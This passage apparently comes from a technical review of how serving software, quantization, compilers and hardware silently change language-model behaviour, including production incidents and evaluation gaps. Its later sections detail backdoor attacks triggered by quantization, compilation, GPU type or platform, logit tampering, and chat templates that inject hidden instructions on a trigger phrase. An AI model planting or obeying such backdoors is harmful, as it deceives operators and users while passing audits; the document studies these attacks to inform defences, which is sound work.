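Liu and colleagues sorted the causes into 28 types in five groups. Faulty program logic accounted for 41% of causes, problems with hardware or other software for 29%, and configuration for 23%. Input and output handling, which includes tokenization and formatting, accounted for only 4%, as did managing memory and other resources. But about a third of the input and output bugs produced unexpected output, compared with about 5% of the problems with hardware or other software, which mostly caused crashes.

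One llama.cpp bug affected Mirostat, a sampling method that adjusts itself during generation. All the engine's workers shared the variable that held Mirostat's running state, so concurrent requests could interfere with each other's token choices. In vLLM, an error in the code that gives the model each token's position produced wrong text. In TensorRT-LLM, a mismatch between an INT8 model file and a BF16 engine also produced wrong text.

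The study probably undercounts the bugs that matter most for safety. Nearly all of its sample consists of problems that someone noticed, reported and labelled as bugs. Crashes and garbled text are easy to notice, but a fault that made a model refuse 3% less often would show none of the five signs of wrong text unless someone compared two set-ups. Liu and colleagues also excluded reports they attributed to users' mistakes, which could have removed many problems with surprising defaults.

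The five signs can still help with automatic testing. The researchers tried many combinations of llama.cpp settings and checked for crashes and the five signs. They found two new bugs, which the developers confirmed and fixed. One caused a crash, and the other made replies the wrong length.

### How serving software can lose a tool call

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how several small faults can combine. Moonshot publishes a test of 4,000 requests for checking whether other providers serve the model correctly. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce this with vLLM, which at first gave only 218 valid calls. The engineer found three faults:

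- **A missing marker:** Kimi's template could add the marker that opens the assistant's turn, but its code did not list this option by name. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that a template's code named, and it dropped this one without an error. The model then often continued the conversation as plain text instead of making a call.
- **A changed data type:** If an earlier message was empty, vLLM replaced it with a list containing one empty piece of text. The template expected plain text, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
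- **A strict parser:** Each call has an identifier, such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained identifiers in another style, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser looked for the full stop, failed to find it and discarded the whole call.

The engineer located the first fault by formatting the prompts outside vLLM and sending it the finished text, which fixed most of the failures. Moonshot then corrected the template, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The fix changed a configuration file and not the weights, so a hash of the weights would have stayed the same.

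Over 300 calls still failed. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. This was the model's own error. Moonshot's service prevents it with a component that blocks the tokens for unavailable tools. vLLM lacked such a component at the time. An evaluator who tested only Moonshot's service would not see the error and might wrongly conclude that the model never tries to call unavailable tools.

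*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment that tool calls can disappear even when no component has a bug. Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a standard tool-calling benchmark, using the template and parser that the documentation recommends for the wider Qwen2.5 family. The model scored zero on a set of simple tasks with this setup, and 96% with a template and parser made for the Coder model. Replacing only one of the two recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196.

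In the failing set-up, the model wrote a recognisable tool call in 166 of the 200 replies. The parser rejected these calls because they were not in the format it was built to read. The server reported no error and returned an empty list of tool calls, just as it would if the model had not written any.

The problem can be worst for the most capable models. Wang and Sang tested Coder models of five sizes on programming tasks with the mismatched parser, and the server reported zero calls for all of them. Replies containing a call that the parser missed rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest model to 80 in 100 for the largest. Many safety tests for AI agents count harmful tool calls, and a test with this fault would give a perfect score to a model that attempted harmful actions in most of its replies. Neither study tested harmful calls, but the fault does not depend on what a call would do.

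Engines also differ in whether they accept a request that offers tools. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Ollama rejected such requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3, two families of small models, but llama.cpp accepted them with the same weights. With default settings, vLLM refused the request for both models tested, and SGLang accepted it but returned any tool call as ordinary text. The paper's test program saved each rejection as if it were a reply from the model. A simple analysis would have reported that Phi-3 and Gemma-3 made valid calls 0% of the time, although neither had run.

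Tang and Zheng recommend that anyone who sees a score of 0% first check whether the server refused the request or returned nothing, and then whether the right parser was running, before attributing the score to the model.

Forcing a model to write valid calls solves the format problem but can prevent the model from finishing. When Tang and Zheng restricted the sampler to valid calls, all nine local models produced one every time in a single-step test. In longer tasks, the weaker models could no longer write an ordinary closing message, so they never stopped. One had made 869 calls in a row when the researchers cut it off. Length limits can instead prevent a model from making any call. Wang and Sang had to turn off reasoning mode in a different model family, Qwen3, because the models used up their whole token allowance first.

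### Predicting the effect of an upgrade

Operators often upgrade parts of their stack, and the parts can depend on each other. In *How to prevent AI inference stack silent failures* (2026), the software company Red Hat tested old and new versions of vLLM with old and new versions of OGX, a layer that passes requests between applications and engines. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 44.8% on multi-step tool use with both old versions and 51.4% with both new ones. It scored 46.0% when only vLLM was upgraded and 43.6% when only OGX was. The small drop from upgrading only OGX could be chance, but the two upgrades clearly helped more together than separately. Red Hat sells the two as a tested package, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

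In *DriftBench*, Vitale (2026) tried to measure such effects systematically and predict them. The dataset contains 236,985 prompts with their replies from 105 configurations, which vary across five models, four GPU types, three serving frameworks (vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM) and three number formats (FP16, FP8 and FP4). All the main tests used greedy decoding. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts whose reply changes between correct and incorrect, or between safe and unsafe, when the configuration changes.

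The flip rate was 16.7% for mathematics, 8.0% for safety prompts, 1.6% for questions about long texts and 0.1% for programming. A team that tested an upgrade only on programming tasks would miss almost all the changes. At a temperature of 0.7, the flip rate was still 5.6% for mathematics and 2.7% for safety prompts. These averages include changes of number format, so they don't show how much of the flip rate is due to the framework alone.

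In one case, an operator planned to keep SGLang but move Llama 3.1 8B to a newer GPU and from FP16 to FP8. Throughput rose by 31% and a standard measure of text prediction was stable, but 124 of 520 safety labels (23.85%) flipped. Vitale reports that this result blocked the upgrade.

Of those 124 replies, 65 went from safe to unsafe and 59 from unsafe to safe, so the total number of unsafe replies rose by only six, or 1.15 percentage points. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would happen more than half the time. The result is good evidence that many individual replies were unstable, but not that the new configuration was less safe overall. Kaya's 8-bit builds showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

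Scoring errors may also explain some of the flips, as they did in Kadadekar's batching experiment. For 59 replies to become safe, at least 11% of the original replies must have been unsafe. That is surprisingly high for a model that gave in to only 2% of attacks in one of Pape and colleagues' tests, but the two tests used different prompts and scorers, so the difference is only a reason for caution.

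Vitale recommends that operators allow fewer than 1% of safety labels to flip. This limit would reject many changes that have no measurable effect on overall safety, including Kaya's 8-bit builds. A strict limit makes sense where a single unsafe answer would do serious harm. In other cases, comparing the number of flips in each direction is more informative.

Vitale trained a statistical model, the Portability Risk Index, to predict drift without running every test. Vitale tested it by leaving one GPU, number format, framework or language model out of the training data and predicting the results for the one left out. The predictions are scored by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

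| Left out of the training data | R² |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 GPU | 0.91 |
| FP4 number format | 0.76 |
| SGLang framework | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 |

The high score for an unseen GPU is less impressive given that the type of GPU accounted for only 0.3% of the index's predictive power. The index could do well on a new GPU while barely using that information. The kind of task and the framework mattered much more. Each score also comes from leaving out a single example, and leaving out a different framework or GPU might give a different result.

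Vitale concludes that operators can use predictions in place of some tests when they change GPUs or number formats, but must measure again whenever they change the framework or the model. This fits the faults described above, since no general formula would have predicted an extra start token in Ollama or a parser that needed a full stop.

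## Production faults that went unnoticed

In August and early September 2025, faults in serving software made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, and some of the faults lasted for weeks. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate bugs. These bugs were in a private system, so outsiders depend almost entirely on the company's account, whereas anyone can inspect the code behind the open-source bugs that Liu and colleagues studied.

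Claude runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own programming interface (API) or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, so it has to check each software change on many execution paths.

| Fault | Claude models affected | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
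| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected the routing |
| Corrupted token choice on TPUs | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus); 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) | No figure | Reversed the configuration change |
| Compiler bug in top-k selection on TPUs | Haiku 3.5; probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus) | No figure | Reversed the change, then adopted exact top-k |

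### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic had configured separate servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read 1 million tokens at once. On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some ordinary short requests to those servers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available machines, accidentally sent many more there. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August.

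That average understates what some people experienced because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a wrong server that had answered one request would probably answer the follow-up questions too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic did not publish how many bad answers the worst-affected users received. The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and was below 4 in a million on Vertex AI.

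The postmortem doesn't explain why servers configured for long inputs did worse on short ones. The cause may be the method used to extend the model's context, since some methods rescale position information for every input, which can hurt performance on short texts. Anthropic did not say whether both groups of servers loaded the same weight files. If they did, checking the weights would not have revealed the error.

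The corrected routing reached Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September.

### Two faults in choosing tokens

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimisation meant to speed up generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test targets the most visible symptom, so it would probably miss a wrong English word inserted by the same fault.

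The third fault had a longer history. Claude normally uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 keeps the first three. The sampler has to rank the tokens, which is complicated because each Claude model is spread over dozens of chips.

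In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to mismatched number formats. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but XLA, the compiler for TPUs, could run some operations in FP32 to save time. Two operations could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable.

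In a simplified example of this fault, one operation computes the highest probability as 0.4010 in FP32, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second operation reads the probabilities in BF16, the top token's probability is rounded to about 0.4004, which is below the threshold, so the sampler discards the token.

Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix this and deployed the new version in late August 2025. They removed the December workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast method for finding the highest-scoring tokens. The method is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the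 most probable token.

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic wrote a short program that reproduced the bug on TPUs, but the program gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Engineers first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. They then realised that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, and reversed the change there too on 12 September. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to FP32. It also worked with Google's compiler team on a fix.

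Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. This describes its intentions, but the effects of a bug can still vary with load. The top-k bug depended on batch size, which on most servers rises and falls with demand, so it may have occurred more often at some times of day.

### Why detection took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

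Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and release each change to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that grades only the final answer gives full marks to a reply in which Claude makes a mistake and then corrects it.

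A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average. Suppose a model solves 80% of test questions normally and 50% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, its overall score falls by only 0.24 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the score's standard error is about 1.3 points. The evaluator would need roughly 110,000 questions for the fall to equal two standard errors. At the peak misrouting rate of 16%, the score would fall by 4.8 points. An evaluator could detect that with 1,000 questions, but only if the test requests went through the same router as users' requests, rather than directly to a correctly configured server.

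The faults also overlapped. In the last week of August, someone using Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API could have been sent to the wrong server, received corrupted tokens or possibly run into the top-k bug, while someone on Vertex AI would almost certainly have noticed nothing. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports contradicted each other and did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic had no good way to match them to recent software changes and did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change.

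Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they needed to reproduce.

Even after finding the first bugs, Anthropic's engineers didn't know the full extent of the damage. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had resolved two issues, according to the incident log *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later it added that the second issue had also affected Opus 3. It closed the incident on 17 September, a day before the routing fix was fully rolled out on Bedrock.

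### What Anthropic changed

Besides fixing the faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where errors such as misrouting can occur. It promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting problems.

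Some engineers thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who noted that there appeared to be no unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Hearn pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug printed its outputs without checking them.

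The criticism is reasonable, but a unit test of top-k alone might have passed, since the bug depended on the surrounding operations. A better test would run the whole sampler on TPUs at many batch sizes and compare its choices with exact top-k. Anthropic could have run such a test before removing the workaround. The test would not have required judging the quality of Claude's answers, because the correct token set is known exactly.

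Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, asked in the same article whether supporting three kinds of chip was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Using a single kind would leave fewer paths to test, although the routing error had nothing to do with differences between chips.

### Later cases in coding products

Two later investigations began with similar complaints but mostly found causes outside the inference stack. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes to Claude Code and related products. The company said its API and inference layer were unaffected.

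- **Less reasoning by default:** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning:** From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
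- **A length limit:** On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations included one on which two models scored 3% lower. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

These changes affected the input that the product sends to the model (x in the notation F(θ, K, x)), not the execution path (K). A perfect check of the weights, kernels and engine would therefore have missed all three.

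Anthropic was slow to detect the problems for some of the same reasons as in 2025. Each change affected different users at different times, which again looked like general, inconsistent decline. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff who used the product themselves. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions engineers tested. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It said it would have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and would run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changed the product's standing instructions.

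OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) reported no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. They instead blamed several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. New features had encouraged some of these shifts. One such feature was compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that work can continue.

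The investigation also missed at least one fault. Fitch, an outside developer, traced it to a security change that first shipped on 1 October 2025. In some set-ups, the change caused commands run by Codex to have different environment settings from those in the user's own terminal, so programs fell back to other behaviour without an error message. The fault appeared only in release builds, and Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings. It was in the program on the user's computer, so it did not change how the model computed its answers.

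### Whether the faults affected safety

Anthropic's two postmortems describe effects on quality but give no refusal rate or other measure of safety behaviour for the affected systems. The routine checks in 2025 included safety evaluations and did not reveal the faults. The published evidence does not show whether this was because Claude's safety behaviour stayed the same, because the evaluations were too insensitive, or because they did not reach the faulty servers.

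The top-k bug could in principle have weakened refusals in a way that ordinary drift cannot. Wu and Xu showed that small logit changes cannot alter a greedy choice when the margin is large, but a sampler that drops the most probable token changes the choice however large the margin is. For example, if the first token of a reply to a harmful request has a 95% chance of being "Sorry", a 3% chance of being "Sure" and a 2% chance of being something else, dropping "Sorry" and rescaling the rest raises the probability of "Sure" to 60%.

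One wrong token would not necessarily make an answer harmful. In Kaya's forced-start tests, most of the unquantized Qwen2.5-3B's replies stayed harmless, and Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But a dropped token could matter more in a tool call, which an application may execute before the model can correct itself.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more recent case, which Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. According to the article, the filters were off for these chats over eleven months. The fault was a gap in a safeguard's coverage rather than an error in the model's arithmetic. Such filters work alongside the model, so testing only whether the model itself refuses would not show that they were off.

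## Models built to change behaviour after conversion or on certain hardware

The changes in behaviour described so far were side effects or mistakes. An attacker can also build a model that behaves well on one execution path and badly on another. Many backdoors activate when the prompt contains a particular phrase. In the attacks below, the trigger is partly or entirely something the operator does, such as quantizing the model, compiling it or running it on a certain chip.

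Someone who inspects the model only on the harmless path finds nothing wrong, and a signature on the weights remains valid when the model runs on the harmful path. *AGENTQ* (2026) demonstrates this with a 9-billion-weight tool-calling model. Two servers loaded identical files and differed only in whether the engine quantized the weights after loading. The model behaved normally in FP16 but carried out the attack in NF4, a 4-bit format. A signature therefore gives false assurance if the attacker published the model or changed the weights before the publisher signed them.

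### Quantization as the trigger

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of attack from small image classifiers to language models. The paper assumes an attacker who can fine-tune an existing model and publish it on a site such as Hugging Face. The attacker can study the common quantization methods but can't change them, and can't control what users do after downloading the model.

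The researchers attacked models with 1 to 7 billion weights, using three quantization methods that people often apply on their own computers. At full precision, the attacked version of StarCoder-3b, a programming model, wrote secure code in 82.6% of test cases, compared with 70.5% for the original. After 8-bit quantization, it did so in 2.8%. Its scores on two general programming tests fell by only about 4 points. A user comparing the full-precision models might choose the attacked one because it looked safer.

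Once quantized, other attacked models refused up to 39% of harmless requests or mentioned a fast-food brand in up to 75% of their answers. At full precision, both rates were below 1%. Safety training didn't prevent the attack. A version of Phi-3-mini, a safety-trained model from Microsoft, mentioned the brand in 0.3% of its answers before quantization and 72% after.

The follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), covers nine GGUF formats and models with up to 8 billion weights. Converting a model to GGUF takes more computing, so a volunteer often does it and uploads the result for others. The volunteer could sign a harmful file without knowing it was harmful.

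Q4_K_M barely changed refusals in Kadadekar's tests of ordinary models, but it gave no protection against this attack. The attacked version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with none of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 75% of them in Q4_K_M, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1 points. Compliance in three other models rose from between 4% and 15% to more than 90%.

Both papers tested adding small random numbers, or noise, to the weights before quantizing as a defence. For Phi-2, another small model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after quantization from 18.5% to 97.5% without hurting its programming score. Ten times as much noise ruined the model. The right amount depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001, and its quality was already lower at 0.001.

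Adding noise is hard to use as a defence against an unknown attack, because defenders can't tell whether they have added enough if they don't know which behaviour to test for. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several defences on four models with up to about 3 billion weights. Noise of 0.001 kept the jailbreak rate below 6% for all three attacks in the main comparison, but a tenth of that amount left it as high as 48%.

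ReQOR, the paper's own method, needs only ordinary prompts. It measures where quantization changes the model's internal calculations most, and adds a small correction that restores the full-precision results there. On Llama 3.2 3B, this cut the jailbreak rate under one attack from 91% to 3% and used about 3% more memory. It also worked against a newer type of attack that largely defeated the earlier defences. But ReQOR corrects the quantized model to match the full-precision one, so it can't remove faults that the full-precision model already has.

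### Compilation as the trigger

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an official, unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. The attacker trains and publishes the model and, in the main tests, knows which compiler the victim will use. The attacker must also get a trigger into the input later, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image.

The attack was tested on six image classifiers, using three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the attacker's trigger pattern had no effect. After compilation, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label to between 97% and 100% of images containing the pattern. The compiled and uncompiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of images without the pattern. The attack also worked on two text classifiers.

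Four standard backdoor detectors, run before compilation, rated the attacked models about as normal as clean ones. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it completely. In three classifiers, it reduced the attack's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% in clean models.

Testing a different compiled version may not reveal the backdoor either. In one experiment, the researchers tied the backdoor to PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. It worked 99.8% of the time there, but no better than chance with the same compiler on a CPU or with either of the other two compilers.

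The paper also reports "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with. The researchers searched for images on which a model's two highest logits were almost equal, so the tiny differences caused by compilation changed the label. They then looked for the part of each image that was enough to change the label at least 80% of the time. These patterns were fairly large, and an optimisation program had to construct them. The finding is better evidence that compilation can change the label when the top logits are nearly tied than that a third of popular models contain backdoors.

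### The GPU as the trigger

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims to make an image classifier mislabel one chosen image on one GPU but not on another. The attack involves no model conversion. The attacker supplies or alters the classifier before deployment and knows that the victim uses more than one kind of GPU, perhaps a small one for development and a larger one for the live service.

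The researchers tested three classifiers on five NVIDIA GPU configurations. The attack usually worked in 94% to 100% of attempts, and the altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. It failed for one classifier between an A100 and a partitioned A100, because their results were identical to the last bit, leaving no difference to exploit. The attack could cover up to four chosen images with a success rate above 50%, but became ineffective with more.

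Changing the batch size stopped the attack in some set-ups but barely affected it in others. Extra training on clean data worked much better. The backdoor survived in at most 6% of cases after one step and in less than 1% after three.

### The serving platform as the trigger

*FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models that generate text. The attacker knows which model the victim will use and can change its stored weights, for example as its publisher. The attacker also has access to the victim's type of platform and at least one other. The attack doesn't require the user to quantize or compile anything, or the prompt to contain a special phrase.

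In the main demonstration, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code when it ran on the victim's hardware, an NVIDIA A100. An auditor tested the model on an H200. Given the same programming tasks, the model wrote exploitable code 49.0% of the time on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200, compared with 11.8% before the training. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than 2 points.

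The 49.0% figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 9 points, so it is imprecise. The researchers fixed the batch size at one, so the attack might work less well on a busy server, where the batch size varies.

Loose and colleagues tested defences on a simpler version of the attack, in which Qwen3-4B began each reply with an invisible character that identified the platform. Running the model in FP32 or deleting the smallest 10% of its weights removed the effect almost completely without noticeably harming the model. Adding random noise was less reliable. They didn't test these defences on the version that writes insecure code, or against an attacker who prepares for them.

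### How practical the attacks are

| Trigger | Type of model | Measured effect | Would ordinary testing reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Language models, up to 9 billion weights | Secure code fell from 82.6% to 2.8% in one model | Yes, if testers use the quantized model and test the affected behaviour |
| Compilation, plus a pattern in the input | Mainly image classifiers | The attacker's label appeared on 97% to 100% of marked images | No, unless the test inputs contain the pattern |
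| Type of GPU, for a few chosen images | Image classifiers | The label differed between GPUs in 94% to 100% of attempts for most pairs | Only if testers try the chosen image on the affected GPU |
| Serving platform | Language model, 8 billion weights | 49.0% exploitable code on the target, 15.7% on the auditor's platform | Yes, if testers check code security on the target platform |

All four attacks require the attacker to supply the model or change it before deployment. This is a realistic threat to anyone who downloads fine-tuned models from strangers. The attacks are much harder to carry out against a company that trains its own models and controls access to the files, although an insider could still do so.

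The attacker must also predict the victim's software or hardware, unless they are an insider who already knows it. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a wrong prediction. They attacked translation models so that 8-bit quantization would make them swap words such as "enemy" and "ally". One model swapped 86% of these terms in the intended format but only 5% to 6% in three 4-bit formats. Another still swapped 46% in NF4, a 4-bit format, so choosing an unexpected format is only a partial defence.

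An attacker can also guess the format more easily when most people use the same few. In the GGUF tests, Egashira and colleagues made one version of Llama 3.1 8B whose attack worked in all nine formats. The model wrote secure code in 100% of test cases at full precision and in 11% to 44% after quantization, depending on the format.

The conditions in these demonstrations differ greatly from those in major commercial services. None of the language models described above has more than 9 billion weights, and two of the attacks mainly target image classifiers. Nobody in these studies attacked a very large model spread over many GPUs.

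None of these papers reports a real attack on users, and Dardini and colleagues did not measure how common such models are. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few people have looked for them. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that popular model-sharing sites did not thoroughly test quantized versions.

### Testing the model that users will receive

The most direct defence is to test the final converted model on the hardware that will serve it, with the same engine, compiler and settings. The tester then sees the behaviour users will get and doesn't need to know how an attacker might have hidden it. Egashira and colleagues mainly recommend that users carefully test quantized models before deploying them.

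Comparing the final model with the original on the same prompts makes a planted change easier to recognise. Harmful behaviour shifted by up to about 10 percentage points in Kaya's tests of ordinary 4-bit models, but rose by 75 to 88 points in the GGUF jailbreak tests. FloatDoor's gap between 49.0% and 15.7% would also be easy to detect, because with 50 independent programming tasks on each platform it would be almost four standard errors.

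This comparison works much less well when the change in behaviour also depends on a trigger in the input. The tool-calling models in *AGENTQ* never chose the attacker's tool without the trigger, even after quantization. If a trigger appears in one in a million normal requests, a test of 1,000 requests has only about a 0.1% chance of including it. *AGENTQ* therefore recommends combining the comparison with a search for inputs that cause unusual behaviour. Restricting the output to valid tool calls stopped the model from choosing the attacker's tool, but not from putting harmful values into an otherwise valid call.

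Defences that change the weights, such as adding noise, pruning and fine-tuning, also create a new model. The publisher's signature no longer covers it, and earlier test results may not apply, so the operator has to run the final tests after applying the defence.

Higher-precision arithmetic can reduce the differences between platforms. Loose and colleagues compared the model's internal numbers on 23 platforms and could distinguish almost all of them. The two pairs they could not tell apart were processors without built-in BF16 support, whose software used FP32 instead. This helps explain why FP32 stopped the invisible-character version of FloatDoor, but FP32 needs twice as much memory for the weights as BF16 and is considerably slower.

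Higher precision isn't a general defence, however. Möller and colleagues' attack and the compiler attack both worked in FP32. When Möller and colleagues ran their FP32 models in mixed precision, which does some of the arithmetic in a less precise format, the success rate dropped to between 10% and 25%. Since lower precision weakened this attack and higher precision stopped FloatDoor, part of the protection may come from using a format the attacker had not planned for. That would help less against someone who knew the operator's choice. An operator with enough memory can avoid the trigger for quantization attacks by keeping the model at its original precision.

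## Attacks on serving software and its supply chain

The attacks in the previous section depend on specially prepared weights. An attacker who can run code inside the serving software doesn't need such weights, because that software controls both what the model reads and what the user receives.

### What an attacker can change

An inference engine reads the weight files when it starts and then works from copies in memory. Anyone who can run code in the engine's process can alter those copies. For each request, they can also add an instruction to the finished prompt, change the logits before the sampler uses them, or edit the reply. None of this changes the files on disk, so their hashes and signatures still match.

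Even a simple change to the logits can have a large effect. At temperature 1, adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^b. If a token has a probability of 1%, adding 5 to its logit raises the probability to 60%. An attacker could also limit the change to certain customers or topics, so that most tests would miss it.

A gateway passes requests between applications and model providers. It usually handles prompts and replies as readable text, so whoever controls it can rewrite both or send the request to a different model, even though the gateway never holds the weights or the full set of logits.

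Attackers can gain this kind of control by putting code into a package that operators install, or by exploiting a flaw in a running server. A modified chat template lets them control only the prompt, but they just have to persuade someone to download a file that contains it.

### Backdoors in chat templates

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker can do by changing a model's chat template. A GGUF file holds both a model's weights and its template. The attacker takes an existing GGUF file, replaces the template and publishes the result. The attacker can't change the weights or the training data and has no access to the victim's servers. The victim downloads the file and assumes its template is the original.

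If T(m) is the prompt that the original template builds from a conversation m, the modified template produces

T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The hidden instruction goes in the part of the prompt meant for the operator's instructions, ahead of them. Without the phrase, the two templates produce identical prompts, so a test that doesn't include it cannot reveal any difference in behaviour. The attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway.

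Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the modified template, with and without the phrase, on 500 inputs per combination. When the hidden instruction was to give wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Either the phrase or the modified template alone changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average.

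In another test, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models included it in 90% of replies when it was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it unless the template had been modified and the phrase was present.

The attack works because models follow instructions, so a larger or more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the factual questions correctly under attack. The choice of engine offers little protection either. In tests of three of the models on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. Attackers who change the template therefore mostly don't have to guess the victim's set-up, unlike those who use quantization or a type of GPU as the trigger.

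The backdoors also affected agents, which use a model to operate tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, 69% with gpt-oss-20b and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the phrase, the rate was at most 0.8%. Qwen3-8B often failed to carry out the hidden instruction because it focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. When the attack succeeded, the model's written reasoning mentioned the instruction, so an operator reading it might have noticed the attack.

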